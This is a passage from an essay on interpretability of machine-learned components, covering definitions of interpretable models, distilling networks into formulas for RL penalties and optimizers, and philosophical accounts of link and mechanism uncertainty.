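An engineer recognizes ordinary elastic bending in the first term and stiffening in the second, and knows not to trust the equation at large forces, where it predicts that pushing harder bends the beam less. If $F$ were hours of study and $u$ a test result, the equation would be just as short, but it would no longer be clear what the terms mean or where the equation stops being valid, because the engineer's interpretation came from knowledge of beams.

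Rowan and Doostan therefore call a model interpretable only if it can be derived from basic physical principles, or if it fills in a measured part of a model that can. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but by this definition became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them. Rowan and Doostan still consider short equations useful because somebody may one day derive them, whereas a derivation is very unlikely to produce the exact function that a large network computes. The halo formula would need a derivation that explains, for example, why the sum should be divided by a term that grows with the halo's own mass.

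Rowan and Doostan's definition is strict, and it would have excluded much useful science when that science was new. People who can use a formula to make predictions and find faults have some understanding, even if they can't yet derive the formula. But Rowan and Doostan are right that a short formula can leave the most interesting question unanswered.

The same is true of Lu and colleagues' penalty, even though it comes with a theory. The theory gives the same guarantees to infinitely many penalties, including PPO's, so it can't explain why this penalty trains agents better than PPO's does.

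Lu and colleagues offer a separate explanation based on exploration. Making a good action more likely may encourage something the agent has only just discovered, or it may strengthen a habit. Making a bad action less likely always reduces exploration. A good penalty should therefore treat good and bad actions differently, as theirs does and PPO's doesn't. In support, they found that agents trained on Ant with either the formula or the network spread their choices more evenly than agents trained with PPO.

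That evidence is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't show that the extra exploration caused the better results. Researchers could test this by adding an entropy bonus to PPO until its agents explore as much, then checking whether the gap in reward closes. They could also combine the formula's line for bad actions with PPO's rule for good ones, and vice versa, to find out which feature matters more. These experiments are much easier with a two-line formula than with the network.

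### Understanding the world through a model

In physics, the goal is usually to understand the world and not just the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan argues that understanding the world depends less on seeing inside a model than on having evidence that connects the model to what it describes. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he ran with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation. It explains real cities only if people there move because of such preferences, and tracking each coin more closely wouldn't help show whether they do.

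Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally hard to interpret. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but it seems to rely partly on which tests doctors chose to order. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers hoped it would support a theory about prenatal hormones, but it used features such as grooming, which are unrelated to the theory.

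If Sullivan is right, distillation by itself adds little to our understanding of the world. A formula for the disease network would still mix signs of illness with doctors' habits. But a formula can help researchers decide which evidence to collect. An equation for pauses in gene copying led Saveliev and colleagues to the drug experiment that supported it. They had searched for that equation directly rather than distilling it, but a distilled one could be used in the same way.

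Sullivan's argument is weak where it compares networks with ordinary software. She rightly notes that a climate scientist whose model computes factorials doesn't need to know which of two procedures the computer uses, but the scientist does know what a factorial is. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the function a large network computes, so nobody can predict how the network will respond to a small change in its input. An accurate formula would supply this knowledge, so distillation can be useful even if the network's inner workings don't matter.

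Another disagreement is about what kind of model a network is. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares machine-learning models to highly idealized toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that this comparison overstates how much machine-learning models explain. Jensen argues that they are grounded in data from the start, and that people lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and classes the models as phenomenological, roughly meaning that they describe a regularity without explaining it.

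Jensen's account fits the halo formula better. The formula works on simulated halos that the researchers had withheld, which is good evidence tying it to the simulation, but readers can't learn from it why density follows that pattern.

Neither account applies directly to a learned optimizer or loss function, because it isn't a model of anything else. People want to understand the component itself, and Sullivan accepts that the inner details matter when the question is how a model works. The useful evidence then comes from experiments on the component or on the formula that replaces it.

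### Which designs are within reach

Researchers can expect a readable formula for a component with few inputs and no memory, such as LPO. They can also get one for some components with memory, if the memory holds a few bits or whole numbers, or if running averages are available as inputs. Large recurrent rules are much harder. LPG's network has about 200,000 parameters, roughly 200 times as many as OPEN's, and Goldie and colleagues didn't attempt a formula for either in recurrent form.

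Goldie and colleagues suggest having a network compress a component's many inputs before the search for a formula begins. This might make a formula easier to find, but it would also make the formula harder to read, because its variables would be another network's outputs. Formulas for language-model layers already have this problem, since their variables are mixtures of unnamed numbers.

They also suggest giving a distilled formula to a language model as a starting point for further improvements. That would be most useful where no good hand-written rule exists, as with LPG, but LPG is also one of the hardest components to distil.

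Many newer machine-made designs, including o3-mini's penalties and the optimizers from OPTScientist, are code from the start. They don't need distilling, but researchers still have to find out why they work. A language model's own explanation is a reasonable first guess, but it needs testing. When o3-mini wrote a replacement for the recurrent version of OPEN, it used the extra inputs only to give each layer its own learning rate. A researcher can test whether that helps by removing the adjustment and training the agents again.
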